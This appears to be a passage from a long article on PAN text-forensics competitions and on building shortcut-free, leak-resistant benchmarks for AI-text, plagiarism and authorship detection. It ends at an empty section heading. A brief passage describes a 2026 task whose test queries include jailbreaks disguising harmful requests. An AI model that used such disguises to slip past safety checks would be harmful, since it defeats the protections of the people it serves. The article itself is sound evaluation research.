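# What authorship and plagiarism detection competitions teach about durable benchmarks for AI-generated content

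## How detection competitions work and why their benchmarks wear out

A shared task is a research competition in which many teams solve one problem on the same data and the organisers score the results. PAN is a series of shared tasks in text forensics, the study of who wrote a text and whether it is original. It has run since 2009, starting with plagiarism detection, later adding author identification, and since 2024 also detecting AI-written text. Each competition produces a benchmark, a set of problems with known answers and a scoring rule, which other researchers can use for years. A benchmark is worth keeping only while a higher score means a better system, and for AI-written text that period can be short.

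### What a shared task consists of

The format is older than PAN. *Ethical Considerations in NLP Shared Tasks* (Parra Escartín, Reijers and colleagues, 2017) dates the first examples to 1987, when US agencies began to evaluate speech-processing systems this way. The model in search engine research is the Text REtrieval Conference, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run every year since 1992. *Shared Tasks as Tutorials* (Elstner, Loebe and colleagues) reduces the experiment to a data set of problems with their solutions and measures for scoring how well a team's output solves them.

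The organisers split the data into a training set and a test set. They release the training data with the answers, and teams use it to build and adjust their detectors. A detector here is any system that decides who or what produced a text, or whether somebody copied it. The organisers keep back the test answers and compare each detector's output with them. Participants can usually raise problems with the evaluation in an adjudication phase before the results are final. The organisers then publish a ranking and an overview of the data, set-up and scores, and the teams publish papers on how their detectors work.

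The papers in which teams describe their systems teach more than the ranking, which shows that a method won but not why. *Sharing Is Caring* (Nissim, Abzianidze and colleagues, 2017) reviewed about 100 shared tasks from 2014 to 2016 and found that roughly 9% of teams published no description of their system. The paper regards competition as a way to attract participants to research but warns that it can also work against the research, because a team that wants to win may tune its system to one data set and one measure, and the result may be useless on the next data set.

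PAN's 2026 competition on AI-written text, *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, provides training files of essays, news articles and fiction. Each text is labelled 0 for human or 1 for AI, along with the name of the model if there was one. The test files contain only an identifier and the text. The detector gives each text a score between 0 and 1. A score below 0.5 means human, above 0.5 means AI, and exactly 0.5 means that the detector declines to answer. The organisers announce in advance that the test will contain surprises, such as new models or unfamiliar ways of disguising AI text, but they don't say which.

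The organisers also supply baselines, which are simple or well-known detectors for entrants to beat. One is a linear classifier that looks at which words a text uses and how often. On the validation data, which is labelled so that teams can check their work, it averages 0.978 over five measures, where 1 is perfect. Binoculars, which uses language models to measure how predictable a text is, averages 0.877, and a method based on file compression averages 0.786. An entrant who scores 0.97 on the same data has therefore shown very little. Differences between detectors are more likely to appear on the hidden test, because it contains surprises.

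The cycle takes most of a year. According to PAN's *Shared Tasks* page, the training data for 2026 came out on 31 January, teams had to submit their software by 7 May and their papers by 28 May, and the conference opened in Jena on 21 September. In most PAN tasks, a team submits a working program, which the organisers run on the hidden data through a platform called TIRA.

### The problems that detectors have to solve

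Plagiarism detection is the search for passages that one text has taken from another. Potthast, Rosso and colleagues (2019), in *A Decade of Shared Tasks in Digital Text Forensics at PAN*, give a precise form of it. Take a suspicious text *d* and a reference collection *D*. Does *d* contain a section *s*, and does some document in *D* contain a section *s′*, such that the similarity of *s* and *s′* is above a threshold? *D* may be as large as the web, so comparing everything with everything is hopeless, and the work falls into two steps:

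1. Source retrieval finds the few documents that might be sources. A typical system cuts the suspicious text into chunks, picks out the key phrases of each chunk, turns them into search queries and downloads the most promising results.
2. Text alignment compares the suspicious text with each candidate and marks the borrowed passages. It starts from small matches, such as four-word sequences that agree once the program has evened out synonyms, word endings and word order. It then joins dense clusters of matches into passages and throws out implausible ones.

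When there is no reference collection, a detector can look for changes in writing style, which may indicate that a passage came from another writer. Researchers call this intrinsic plagiarism detection. Rosso, Potthast and colleagues point out in *Evolution of the PAN Lab on Digital Text Forensics* that, with or without a reference collection, the software finds evidence of text reuse, which may or may not be enough to judge that an author plagiarised. They kept the word "plagiarism" because people search for it.

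Authorship attribution is the task of identifying which of several candidates wrote a disputed text, given samples of each candidate's writing. In the closed-set version, the true author is always one of the candidates. In the open-set version, the author may be someone else, so the detector must be able to reject every candidate. Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether a single candidate wrote the text. Rosso and colleagues treat verification as the fundamental problem because anyone can turn the other author-identification problems into a series of verifications. Attribution among ten suspects, for example, becomes ten verifications. Verification is also easier to study, since the number of candidates no longer affects the score. Both problems are hard because nobody agrees on how to quantify style. A marker that identifies an author in one genre may vanish in another, and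 a short text contains few markers.

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a human or a generator (an AI model together with its settings and prompt) produced a text. Its difficulty depends heavily on the form of the question. In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) arrange seven versions from easiest to hardest. In the easiest, the detector receives two texts, knows that exactly one is human, and has to pick it. The versions in between weaken that guarantee, for instance by allowing both texts to come from machines or both from humans. In the hardest, the detector receives one text and nothing to compare it with, as a teacher does with a suspicious essay. A related problem is to identify which model produced a text, and *Authorship Attribution in Multilingual Machine-Generated Texts* (2025)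 argues that the need for this grows as companies release more models.

The older distinction between attribution and verification matters here. Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Two Paradigms of LLM Detection* that researchers often treat AI-text detection as attribution without saying so. A detector that has learned to separate humans from a fixed list of models is in effect choosing among known candidates, and it may have no good way to recognise text from a model released later.

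Provenance is where a piece of content came from. The evidence for it may be a watermark (a pattern hidden in the content), signed metadata (a record attached to a file, with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes), or an analysis of the content itself, as in AI-text detection. In PAN's 2026 *Text Watermarking* competition, teams submit a program that inserts a watermark into existing political speeches. The organisers then alter the texts in ways the teams do not know beforehand, and the program has to detect its own watermark in the altered texts. The watermark must also be inconspicuous to readers. Unlike a style detector, a watermark works only on text that somebody chose to mark.

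Misuse detection means recognising that somebody is using an AI system, or its output, for a harmful purpose. PAN took on a similar problem long before chatbots, in a 2012 task on finding sexual predators in chat logs. Its closest current task covers reasoning trajectories, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of test query: open requests for harmful content, jailbreaks that disguise such requests, and harmless questions that happen to contain alarming words. The detector must judge the safety of the reasoning and the answer separately. The harmless questions test whether a detector merely reacts to single words, since such a detector would flag them too. Identifying the author hardly helps with this task, because the same model can write both safe and unsafe answers.

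### PAN from 2007 to 2026

PAN began in 2007 as a workshop at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference. Its name comes from the workshop's title, which listed plagiarism analysis, authorship identification and near-duplicate detection. After a second workshop in 2008, the organisers ran their first competition, on plagiarism detection, in 2009. The field needed a competition because, according to Rosso and colleagues, researchers had for decades created their own test data and measures and rarely compared their methods with anyone else's, so a newcomer had to guess which approach was best.

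Since 2010 PAN has been part of CLEF, a yearly European conference centred on evaluation. The plagiarism tasks ran for seven years, until 2015. In 2011 it came out that Germany's defence minister, Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, had copied from more than 200 sources in his 400-page dissertation. Volunteers uncovered this case and those that followed by hand, with almost no help from detection software, and collected their findings in wikis. These theses gave the organisers a rare supply of real plagiarism, though probably a skewed one, because the volunteers may well have missed careful paraphrase.

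The organisers added author identification to the programme in 2011 and concentrated on verification from 2013 to 2015. In 2016 they added the opposite problem, author obfuscation, in which a program rewrites a text so that verification fails. From 2018 they used fan fiction, stories that amateurs write about the characters of existing works, to test whether detectors could recognise an author across fictional worlds.

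The AI-text task, named "Voight-Kampff" after the machine that tells humans from replicants in the film *Blade Runner*, began in 2024. PAN runs it with ELOQUENT, a CLEF lab that evaluates generative language models. ELOQUENT's participants produce machine texts meant to fool the detectors that PAN's participants build. The 2024 edition used the easiest of the seven versions, in which a human wrote exactly one of two texts, and received 30 valid detectors. The 2025 edition switched to single texts (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN*) and received 24. The organisers also added a second competition that year on six kinds of mixed human and AI authorship, from a human draft polished by a model to a machine draft edited by a human. They did not repeat it in 2026.

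The 2026 programme had five tasks: AI-text detection, watermarking, reasoning trajectories, a long-running task on finding the points in a document where the author changes, and plagiarism detection, revived in 2025 for text that a language model has reworked from its sources.

PAN is useful evidence partly because of its size, since few other groups have had to rebuild tests for related problems so many times. *Overview of PAN 2024* (Ayele, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) lists 73 shared tasks since 2007 and 57 data sets that PAN assembled itself. By 2026 there had been 82 tasks, with more than 1,100 software submissions since 2012. Rosso and colleagues counted just over 300 submissions up to 2017. Interest has continued in the years of AI-text detection, with 112 software submissions and 70 papers in 2025.

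### Three ways a benchmark stops being informative

A durable benchmark is one on which a better score goes on meaning a better detector. It can lose that property in three ways:

- Its answers leak to the teams, or detectors can guess them from shortcuts, accidental properties of the data that predict the right answer without solving the problem.
- Its test becomes too easy, so that the leading systems all score near the top and the ranking no longer separates them (saturation).
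- Its data no longer resemble the texts in circulation.

Some of these failures are harder to see in the scores than others. Saturation is visible in any table of results. A leak or a shortcut looks like progress, at least until someone tries the winning detector on other data. Stale data do not show in the scores at all, because the detectors are as outdated as the test, and the benchmark can keep producing clear rankings for years.

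This staleness is much worse in AI-text detection than in the older tasks. A dead novelist's style does not change, and a benchmark of copied passages stays relevant as long as people copy in roughly the same way. In AI-text detection, the "author" is a commercial product that its maker replaces every few months. PAN releases its training data almost eight months before the conference, and the organisers have to generate the machine texts even earlier, so a model that was new when they prompted it can be out of date by the conference.

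The models used to generate text for these competitions change quickly. For the 2025 competition, the organisers used 14 models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and o3-mini. The 2026 overview gives Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-Thinking as examples of the models that would supply AI-written reasoning for that year's new task. Of these four, only DeepSeek-R1 had a counterpart on the 2025 list. The 2024 overview reported that the strongest detectors separated human from machine text, but rightly qualified this finding with "at least given the latest generation of large language models".

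A detector may survive several generations of models if it relies on habits that many of them share, but it will probably fail sooner if it relies on the quirks of one. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), which describes an entry in the 2026 reasoning task, reports that features tied to particular generators separated the classes strongly in the training data but never fired on texts from outside the training domain, while measures of vocabulary and compressibility kept working. The cause was a domain shift, meaning a change of topic, genre, language or length between training and test texts, and the generators themselves need not have changed. But a feature that depends on one generator's habits is likely to fail in the same way once people stop using that generator.

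## Building test data without shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern in the test data that can inflate scores but has nothing to do with who wrote the text. A generator's habits, by contrast, are real evidence of where a text came from, even if they soon go out of date. Organisers usually create shortcuts unknowingly while they collect, cut and format their material, so a benchmark's scores can be inflated from the first day. The best-documented case at PAN comes from authorship verification, and some of PAN's organisers exposed it.

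### Six biases in PAN's verification data

In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification*, Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues (2019) found that a very simple verifier did suspiciously well on PAN's data. They named it BAFF, for "Basic and Fairly Flawed". It counts the three-character sequences in each of the two texts and calculates seven numbers that show how much the texts differ. Two are cosine similarities, which compare the proportions of the counts, once with plain frequencies and once with TF-IDF weights (explained below). Four are textbook measures of the distance between two distributions: Kullback-Leibler divergence, skew divergence, Jensen-Shannon divergence and Hellinger distance. The seventh is the difference in average sentence length. An off-the-shelf learning algorithm then uses the seven numbers to decide whether the texts have the same author.

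On the PAN 2015 test, BAFF with a decision tree reached an accuracy of 0.768. That year's winner, a neural network by Douglas Bagnall, had a C@1 of 0.757 (C@1 is accuracy with some credit for declining to answer). PAN's final score also took into account how well a system ranks the cases, and by that score BAFF would have come second, with 0.573 to Bagnall's 0.614. On the essays of the 2014 competition, it would have come first. These comparisons slightly overstate how well BAFF did, because a one-point difference on 500 cases could be due to chance, and the decision tree was the best of four algorithms (the others scored between 0.660 and 0.700). Still, a method this crude should not have come close, and it had little success when the researchers applied it to other verification problems.

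They removed the seven measures one at a time to see which mattered. Most made little difference, but without the TF-IDF similarity BAFF lost 19 percentage points. In its usual form, TF-IDF multiplies a sequence's frequency in a text by log(*N*/*df*), where *N* is the number of texts in some collection and *df* is the number of those texts that contain the sequence. Rare sequences therefore count for more. Hardly anyone asks which collection supplies *df*, and in BAFF's case it was the test set. From there the researchers worked through the whole evaluation and found six biases:

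1. Corpus-relative features. A forensic linguist with one disputed letter has no test set from which to calculate document frequencies. In a small test set, these frequencies also let a learning algorithm reconstruct part of the answers.
2. Feature scaling. BAFF stretched each measure to run from 0 to 1 over the whole data set. This is routine in machine learning, but it means that every test case affects the result of every other.
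3. Uneven plain text. The files differed in their ellipses, quotation marks, dashes, indentation and line breaks, and some had curly braces for parentheses. Such details mostly come from whoever transcribed or converted the text, yet a program that counts character sequences treats them as style.
4. Too few authors. The 500 test cases of 2015 came from 15 stage plays by six authors. Corpus builders get that many cases out of so little text by cutting works into chunks, pairing the same author's chunks repeatedly and using those authors again in the different-author cases.
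5. Accidental overlap. Two chunks of one play share speakers' names, topic words and repeated phrases, so same-author pairs resemble each other for reasons unrelated to style. PAN's 2014 fan fiction even contained passages from the original books.
6. Test conflation. A verifier could read all the test cases before answering any of them, which a platform can prevent by handing over one case at a time.

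The biases reinforce each other. The researchers reran the decision tree with document frequencies from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English that has nothing to do with PAN, and with and without the scaling:

| Source of the document frequencies | Measures scaled over the data set | Measures not scaled |
|---|---|---|
| PAN 2015 texts | 0.768 | 0.622 |
| Brown corpus | 0.598 | 0.590 |

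Guessing scores about 0.5. Either habit alone raised the score very little, but together they raised it by about 18 points. This makes such problems hard to spot from a team's description of its system, since each step looks harmless and most machine learning papers include both.

To replace the data, Bevendorff and colleagues built a corpus from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books. They used only adventure and science fiction from the 19th and 20th centuries, so that genre and period would not identify authors. Within each combination of genre and period, no author appears in more than one case. When a case pairs two texts by the same author, they come from different books and, where possible, different series. The researchers removed titles, footnotes, obvious quotations and the underscores that mark italics, standardized the punctuation, and replaced every line break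 or run of spaces with a single space.

They then tested the corpus with TF-IDF similarity, the feature that had exposed the old one's weakness. A classifier that used only this feature got 74% right on the PAN 2015 data and 57% on the new corpus. BAFF's other six measures still reached about 70% on the new corpus, so the cleaning had left some real differences in style to detect. The drawback is that the new corpus is small. It needed 390 authors for 274 cases, of which only 82 are for testing. At an accuracy of 70%, the standard error on 82 cases is about five points, which is too large to rank systems with similar scores.

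### Names and topics in the fan-fiction data

PAN solved the shortage of authors by using fan fiction. Its 2020 data set draws on about 50,000 authors writing in some 4,000 fandoms (a fandom is the film, book or series on which a story is based). With up to 275,000 pairs of texts, it is large enough to train neural networks. In the 2020 competition, all the test authors and fandoms had appeared in training. Systems from 2020 did better on the 2021 test than on the 2020 test, even though the 2021 test used new authors and fandoms, which should have made it harder.

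Brad, Manolache and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Authorship Verification Experimental Setups*, tried to find out what the systems had picked up. They divided the public PAN data in five ways, with less and less in common between training and test. They then compared O2D2, the winner of 2021, with BERT, a general-purpose language model that they trained for the task. The scores are averages of four measures, out of 100:

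| Split | New authors in the test? | New fandoms in the test? | BERT | O2D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | no | no | 95.6 | 96.4 |
| Clopen | some | no | 97.4 | 96.0 |
| Open, unseen authors | yes | no | 90.2 | 92.6 |
| Open, unseen fandoms | no | yes | 91.6 | 95.1 |
| Open, all | yes | yes | 88.7 | 67.5 |

BERT's score fell about seven points between the easiest and the hardest split, which is roughly how much it had gained from familiar authors and fandoms. O2D2's collapse on the last split is harder to interpret, because it scored 80.6 on the validation data for the same split. Brad and colleagues suspect its calibration step, which turns raw scores into probabilities.

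The researchers also used a technique that estimates how much each word contributed to a model's decision. In the examples they inspected, BERT trained on the closed split relied on the names of fictional characters. Since these names say little about an author's style, the researchers replaced every named entity with its type (so that "Wolverine" became "person") and retrained. On the hardest split, with a smaller training set, BERT's score rose from 81.7 to 83.1. It rose more, from 67.0 to 72.6, on posts from a Reddit forum about the darknet, which have hardly anything in common with fan fiction. The Reddit result is the better evidence that names were not a genuine mark of authorship, because hiding such a mark in training should have lowered the score on unfamiliar material. A variant of BERT that processes text character by character also improved on average, but it scored lower on two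 of the four measures.

New fandoms in the test are also less new than their labels suggest. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, point out that a random division by fandom can put *X-Men: Evolution* in training and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test, or *Batman* on one side and *DC Superheroes* on the other. They call this topic leakage, and they propose a way to choose fandoms that are far apart:

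1. Convert every text into a vector that represents its content, and average the vectors of each fandom.
2. Start with the fandom that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
3. For each remaining fandom, calculate its similarity to every fandom chosen so far, and multiply the mean of these similarities by the highest of them. The highest value matters because a fandom may have one near-twin and otherwise resemble nothing.
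4. Add the fandom with the lowest product, and repeat until there are enough. Discard the rest.

The ranking of five verifiers was more stable across test portions with 70 fandoms chosen this way than with 70 chosen at random (average rank correlation of 0.92 versus 0.86).

Sawatphol and colleagues also built a verifier that was designed to do badly. Its input is each text with the most frequent words masked, which leaves mostly content words ("dogs", "garden") and little grammar. Its overall score fell from 0.874 on random fandoms to 0.852 on the separated ones. This drop was statistically significant and the largest among the stronger systems, but 0.852 is still very high for a program with almost no access to style. Separating the fandoms seems to have removed only a small part of the clues to authorship that content words provide. It also requires topic labels and discards most of the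 data. O2D2, which needs a lot of training text, scored only about 0.65 on either version.

### Cleaning human and machine texts

In AI-text detection, the human and machine texts are collected in different ways, which creates more opportunities for shortcuts. A detector can identify human articles by the menus and captions left over from their web pages, and machine articles by the chat program's frequent announcements of what it is about to do.

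For PAN's first AI-text competition, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) matched human and machine articles by topic so that detectors could not use the subject to tell them apart. They collected 1,359 American news articles from 2021, which people had almost certainly written because GPT-3.5 had not yet been released. GPT-4 Turbo summarised each article in ten points and recorded its type, audience, political stance, dateline and quoted speakers. Language models then wrote new articles from these notes, so every human text had machine counterparts about the same events.

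The organisers then cleaned the texts by hand. They removed page footers, navigation fragments and figure captions from the human articles. From the machine articles, they removed chat phrases ("Here's your article:"), refusals, placeholders such as "[your name]", numbered paragraphs, excessive bullet points and notes on the word count. Many models listed the requested quotations at the end instead of using them in the article. Except for Llama 2, the open models left more unwanted text of this kind than the commercial ones.

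The last problem was that the human articles were generally longer. The organisers fitted a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which suits text lengths) to the lengths of the machine texts. For each human article, they drew a target length from this distribution and cut the article at the nearest paragraph end within 200 characters. In the test pairs, they trimmed both texts to about the same number of words. Drawing target lengths is better than cutting everything at one fixed length because it preserves the natural spread. But the cuts could also reveal which texts are human, since a shortened news article stops in the middle while a machine article may still have its closing paragraph.

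To check the result, the organizers entered a detector that used only the number of characters in each text. Its average score was 0.604 over all variants of the test and 0.602 on the main one. It picked the human text in about 60% of the pairs, so length still helped a little in identifying the human text. It also finished above ten of the 30 submitted systems, partly because PAN subtracted points for unstable results and a length counter is very stable. But it also beat three entries on the main test. A baseline like this takes very little effort to build and tests both the data and the submitted systems.

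*Are AI Detectors Good Enough?* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) gives length statistics for 17 collections of human and machine text, which show how unusual this care was. In HC3, a widely used set of human and ChatGPT answers, the median machine answer is more than twice as long as the median human one (1,012 against 422). In M4, also widely used, the human texts are on average twice as long as the machine texts. A detector that learned from HC3 to treat long texts as machine-written would be wrong about M4. In PAN's 2024 data, the medians were 2,731 for machines and 2,868 for humans. When Gritsai and colleagues trained the same type of detector on each collection, it scored 0.998 on HC3 and 0.826 on PAN's data. Cleaner data could explain this gap, but the two collections also differ in genre and generators.

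Benchmark builders can also match lengths without cutting texts. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) pairs each human answer with a machine answer whose word count is within 20% of the human answer's. This method discards texts without a match, so very short human answers and very long machine answers may become rare.

Human and machine texts must also be cleaned in the same way. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026) lists sensible steps for human texts: remove duplicates, web addresses, emojis and article dates, and make punctuation and spacing uniform. If the machine texts do not go through the same program, a detector can identify them by a stray emoji or a double space.

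### What recent audits of AI-text benchmarks found

Many benchmark builders skipped this work. Dingfelder and Riess (2025), in *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper*, searched the popular benchmark DetectRL for phrases that belong to a chat rather than the requested text, and found possible cases in 20,325 of its 56,000 entries. Of the texts by Claude-instant, 94.7% opened with "Here is" or something similar, while ChatGPT's texts contained almost none of these phrases. The benchmark also included about 1,700 refusals from Google's PaLM as examples of machine-written prose.

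Dingfelder and Riess tested whether a detector relied on leftover phrases. They trained it on the Claude texts, and it classified 99.9% of them correctly. When they put the words "Here is a 7 sentence abstract for the provided article title" in front of 560 human texts, the detector labelled 492 of them as AI. After the same training on cleaned data, it mislabelled only 16. Anyone who knew of the weakness could have made a human-written essay look machine-written by adding one line.

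Their cleaning procedure is worth copying because it has a second pass. The researchers first used search patterns to remove known phrases, and they discarded refusals entirely. They then scored the cleaned texts with a detector trained on the contaminated data and rechecked any that still scored as very machine-like. They also rechecked texts that had become much shorter than their human counterparts, since the patterns had probably cut too much. They used a language model to fix these texts, instructing it to change nothing else. That step also needs a check, because the second model can leave traces of its own style in the text.

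Formatting can reveal even more than phrases do about whether a text is machine-generated. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) examined ten collections of scientific texts from six benchmarks. They built a simple classifier that saw none of the words, only 27 surface features such as sentence length, comma rate and the number of line breaks. Its macro-F1, an average over the human and machine classes, ranged from 0.833 to 0.997. On the three collections of abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, it beat every real detector they tried.

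The cause was a small difference in formatting. The human abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, at about 76 characters per line, while the machine abstracts were each a single block of text. In the arXiv part of a large 2024 competition, SemEval Task 8, the rule "if the text contains a double space, a human wrote it" is 99% accurate. A successor competition in 2025 removed the double spaces but left most of the difference in line breaks.

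Some detectors do use this cue. Voznyuk and Grabovoy re-wrapped machine-written abstracts to look like the human ones, changing only the line breaks. As a control, they re-wrapped the same abstracts in the machine pattern. After they subtracted the control's effect, the human pattern reversed between 42% and 58% of the correct decisions of one public detector that had not been trained on these benchmarks. These percentages cover only the machine abstracts the detector had originally recognised, which were fewer than half. The scores of another detector, RADAR, hardly changed. A system can use the cue only if it keeps line breaks when it processes text. RoBERTa, which keeps them, scored at least 0.995 on the arXiv collections, while DeBERTa, which discards them before the text reaches the model, scored between 0.687 and 0.773. Ranking the two on these data would not measure their ability to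 recognise AI text.

Removing formatting differences from training data can help detectors work on other data. RoBERTa trained on the raw arXiv collections scored only 0.333 on four benchmarks without the formatting difference, the same as if it had put every text in one class. Trained on the same collections with uniform formatting, it scored 0.652. But across all ten collections, the strength of the surface cues did not predict how badly detectors would transfer to other data. Dingfelder and Riess likewise found that cleaning DetectRL did not improve their detector's results on other kinds of text. A shortcut makes a benchmark's scores meaningless, but removing it doesn't ensure that detectors trained on the data will work elsewhere.

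A high score from a crude classifier does not always mean the test data is faulty. Two of the six benchmarks, GPABench2 and CHEAT, had almost no formatting difference between classes, yet a word-frequency classifier still separated the classes nearly perfectly. The machine-written abstracts used words of a different average length, which Voznyuk and Grabovoy regard as a real difference in style that a detector may fairly use. Such a benchmark is too easy, but it still tests detectors on writing style rather than formatting.

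### Silence in the ASVspoof recordings

Speech research had the same experience with its main competition, ASVspoof, in which systems have to tell real voices from synthetic or replayed ones. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the real recordings in the 2019 data began and ended with longer silences. Speech synthesisers usually produce none, because their developers trim silence from the training material. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached up to 85% accuracy. Its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common, was 15.1%, against 50% for guessing. RawNet2, one of the official baselines, had an error of 3.6% with the silences and 15.5% after training on trimmed recordings.

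Some of that increase may be legitimate. As Müller and colleagues note, real silence contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may not imitate well, so a detector may reasonably use it. Trimming removes both this noise and the duration of the silence, but only the duration was an accident of the data.

*Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (2019) warned that silence was a trivial cue in the part of the data that covers replayed speech. The organisers responded in the 2021 edition by mixing hidden subsets into the ordinary test data, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *ASVspoof 2021*. Some of these subsets have the non-speech segments removed, and *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) still uses them for that reason. The design works well for a benchmark that people already rely on,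 since the old scores stay comparable and a second score exposes the shortcut. It does not repair the detectors, however, and *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) reports that systems retrained without silence improved on familiar synthesisers but still had trouble with unfamiliar ones.

### Control documents

In the examples so far, organisers could remove or balance the accidental property, but sometimes it is part of the task. In PAN's revived plagiarism task of 2025, detectors had to find paragraphs that a language model had paraphrased from another paper, so all the copied paragraphs were machine-written. If everything else in the data had been human-written, an ordinary AI-text detector could have found the plagiarism without using the source.

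Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, dealt with this by adding documents that contained machine-written text but no plagiarism. They planned 100,000 pairs of scientific papers. In 75% of the pairs, one paper contained paraphrased paragraphs from the other. In 5%, both papers were untouched. In the remaining 20%, which they call "altered", a model had paraphrased some of a paper's *own* paragraphs. About half of the plagiarised papers also contained some altered paragraphs, so machine style did not identify the plagiarised passages in those papers. The organisers did this partly for ethical reasons. Many researchers now use language models to polish their prose, and a detector that treats this as plagiarism produces false accusations.

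The controls exposed a flaw in two of the organisers' own baselines. The submitted systems flagged altered passages less often than plagiarised ones, but these two baselines flagged them more often, in one case twice as often. Both baselines compared the meaning of paragraphs, and the organisers had deliberately paired papers on similar subjects, so the baselines were mostly detecting shared topics.

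The organisers admit that a detector could still take one shortcut by looking for breaks in the argument. They made the plagiarism by replacing paragraphs in a finished paper, so an inserted paragraph may not follow from the one before it. For a tenth of the paragraphs, the model saw the preceding text and could adapt to it. For later editions, the organisers plan to generate whole articles from several sources.

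### A shortcut audit before release

These cases suggest checks that an organiser can run in a few days, starting with the ones that take the least work. There is no agreed score at which a release should be stopped. A fixed limit makes sense only for properties that cannot be evidence of authorship, such as line breaks, or length once the organisers have matched it. AUC is a suitable measure for these properties. It is the probability that the baseline ranks a random machine text above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5, and 0.4 is as bad as 0.6 because a detector can reverse the ranking.

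A reasonable policy is to accept AUCs up to 0.55, investigate anything higher and stop the release above 0.60. The lower limit is achievable, since checks on the formatting of GPABench2 and CHEAT gave 0.52 to 0.55. PAN's length baseline in 2024 was about 0.60. The checks should run on all the data, because small samples are unreliable. The standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013 with 1,000 texts per class, but 0.064 with 41.

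1. Count the independent sources. List how many authors, books and prompts lie behind the cases, and look for near-duplicates across training and test. Stop if a few sources supply most of the cases, as six playwrights did in 2015.
2. Search for leftovers: chat openings, refusals, placeholders, page furniture. Then read a random sample from each generator, because a search finds only what somebody thought of. Stop if any phrase is common in one class and almost absent from the other.
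3. Run a baseline on length alone, in characters and in words, and apply the limits above.
4. Run a baseline on formatting alone (line breaks, repeated spaces, types of quotation mark and dash), using the exact files that teams will receive. Apply the same limits.
5. Run a classifier on a few dozen surface features, before and after making the format uniform. In the ten scientific collections, this either cost the classifier less than 0.03 or almost 0.20 and more, so a drop above 0.05 is a good reason to stop.
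6. Run a word-frequency classifier, once on the full texts and once with names replaced. For authorship data, add BAFF and a version that sees only content words. If one of these equals the best serious detector, look at the features that carry most weight. Names, topics and debris should stop the release. Ordinary vocabulary means that the benchmark is sound but easy, and the 0.978 that a linear classifier averages on PAN's 2026 validation data needs exactly this inspection.
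7. Run a detector for the neighbouring question, such as an AI-text detector on plagiarism data, without the source documents. Stop if it separates the copied cases from the control documents.
8. When the first strong systems exist, edit the test texts without changing the words, as in the re-wrapping experiment, and include a placebo edit. If many decisions change, correct the data before publishing a ranking.

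Voznyuk and Grabovoy recommend publishing the surface classifier's score, with the value for each feature, alongside every data set. Users can then subtract that score from any result, including results from systems built after the audit.

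## Keeping the test data hidden

Removing shortcuts makes a test set sound when it is released, but how long it stays sound depends on who can see it. Test leakage is any route by which information about the answers reaches a detector or its developers. Organisers determine most of these routes when they decide whether to release the test texts with the answers, the texts alone, or nothing.

### Three ways to run a test

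Organisers who publish a test set put both the texts and the answers online. Developers run their detectors on their own computers and report the score. *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2019) calls this "pseudo-blind" evaluation because it relies on developers ignoring the test data until their software is ready. It costs the organisers almost nothing, and anyone can check a result. But everybody can see the answers from then on, including the companies that collect web pages to train language models. Even without cheating, a developer who tries ten versions of a detector on the test set and reports the best one has fitted it to the test a little.

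Most shared tasks use run submissions, in which teams download the test texts without the answers, process them on their own computers and send back a file of answers. The files are tiny and each team fixes its own software, so the organisers need little more than a scoring program. However, every team gets the test texts. In *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023) point out that seeing the test inputs can influence how researchers design a method, unless they deliberately avoid looking. In AI-text detection, a team could also search the web for the human originals or ask people to label the texts by hand, and the organisers would see only good answers.

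With software submission, teams send a working program, and the organisers run it on texts that the teams never see. Teams can learn about those texts only from what the organisers let them see, such as scores, error messages and the program's output. The organisers have to provide hardware, run untrusted code and help with debugging. Teams have to adapt their programs to the organisers' machines and trust the organisers to protect their code from theft.

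None of these arrangements helps if the files reveal the answers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from more than a decade of contests on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. In a contest on finding artificial signals in radio telescope recordings, the organisers had processed the files class by class, so the timestamps revealed which class each file belonged to. They had also calculated the artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which caused a tiny difference in averages that was enough to separate the classes. In a contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper with a graph and summary statistics of the test data.

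When participants submit software, they can't see the test files, but their programs can still read them, including their timestamps. Organisers should shuffle the items, give them random identifiers and write all the files in one pass, so that the order, names and timestamps don't reveal the answers.

### PAN's switch to software submission

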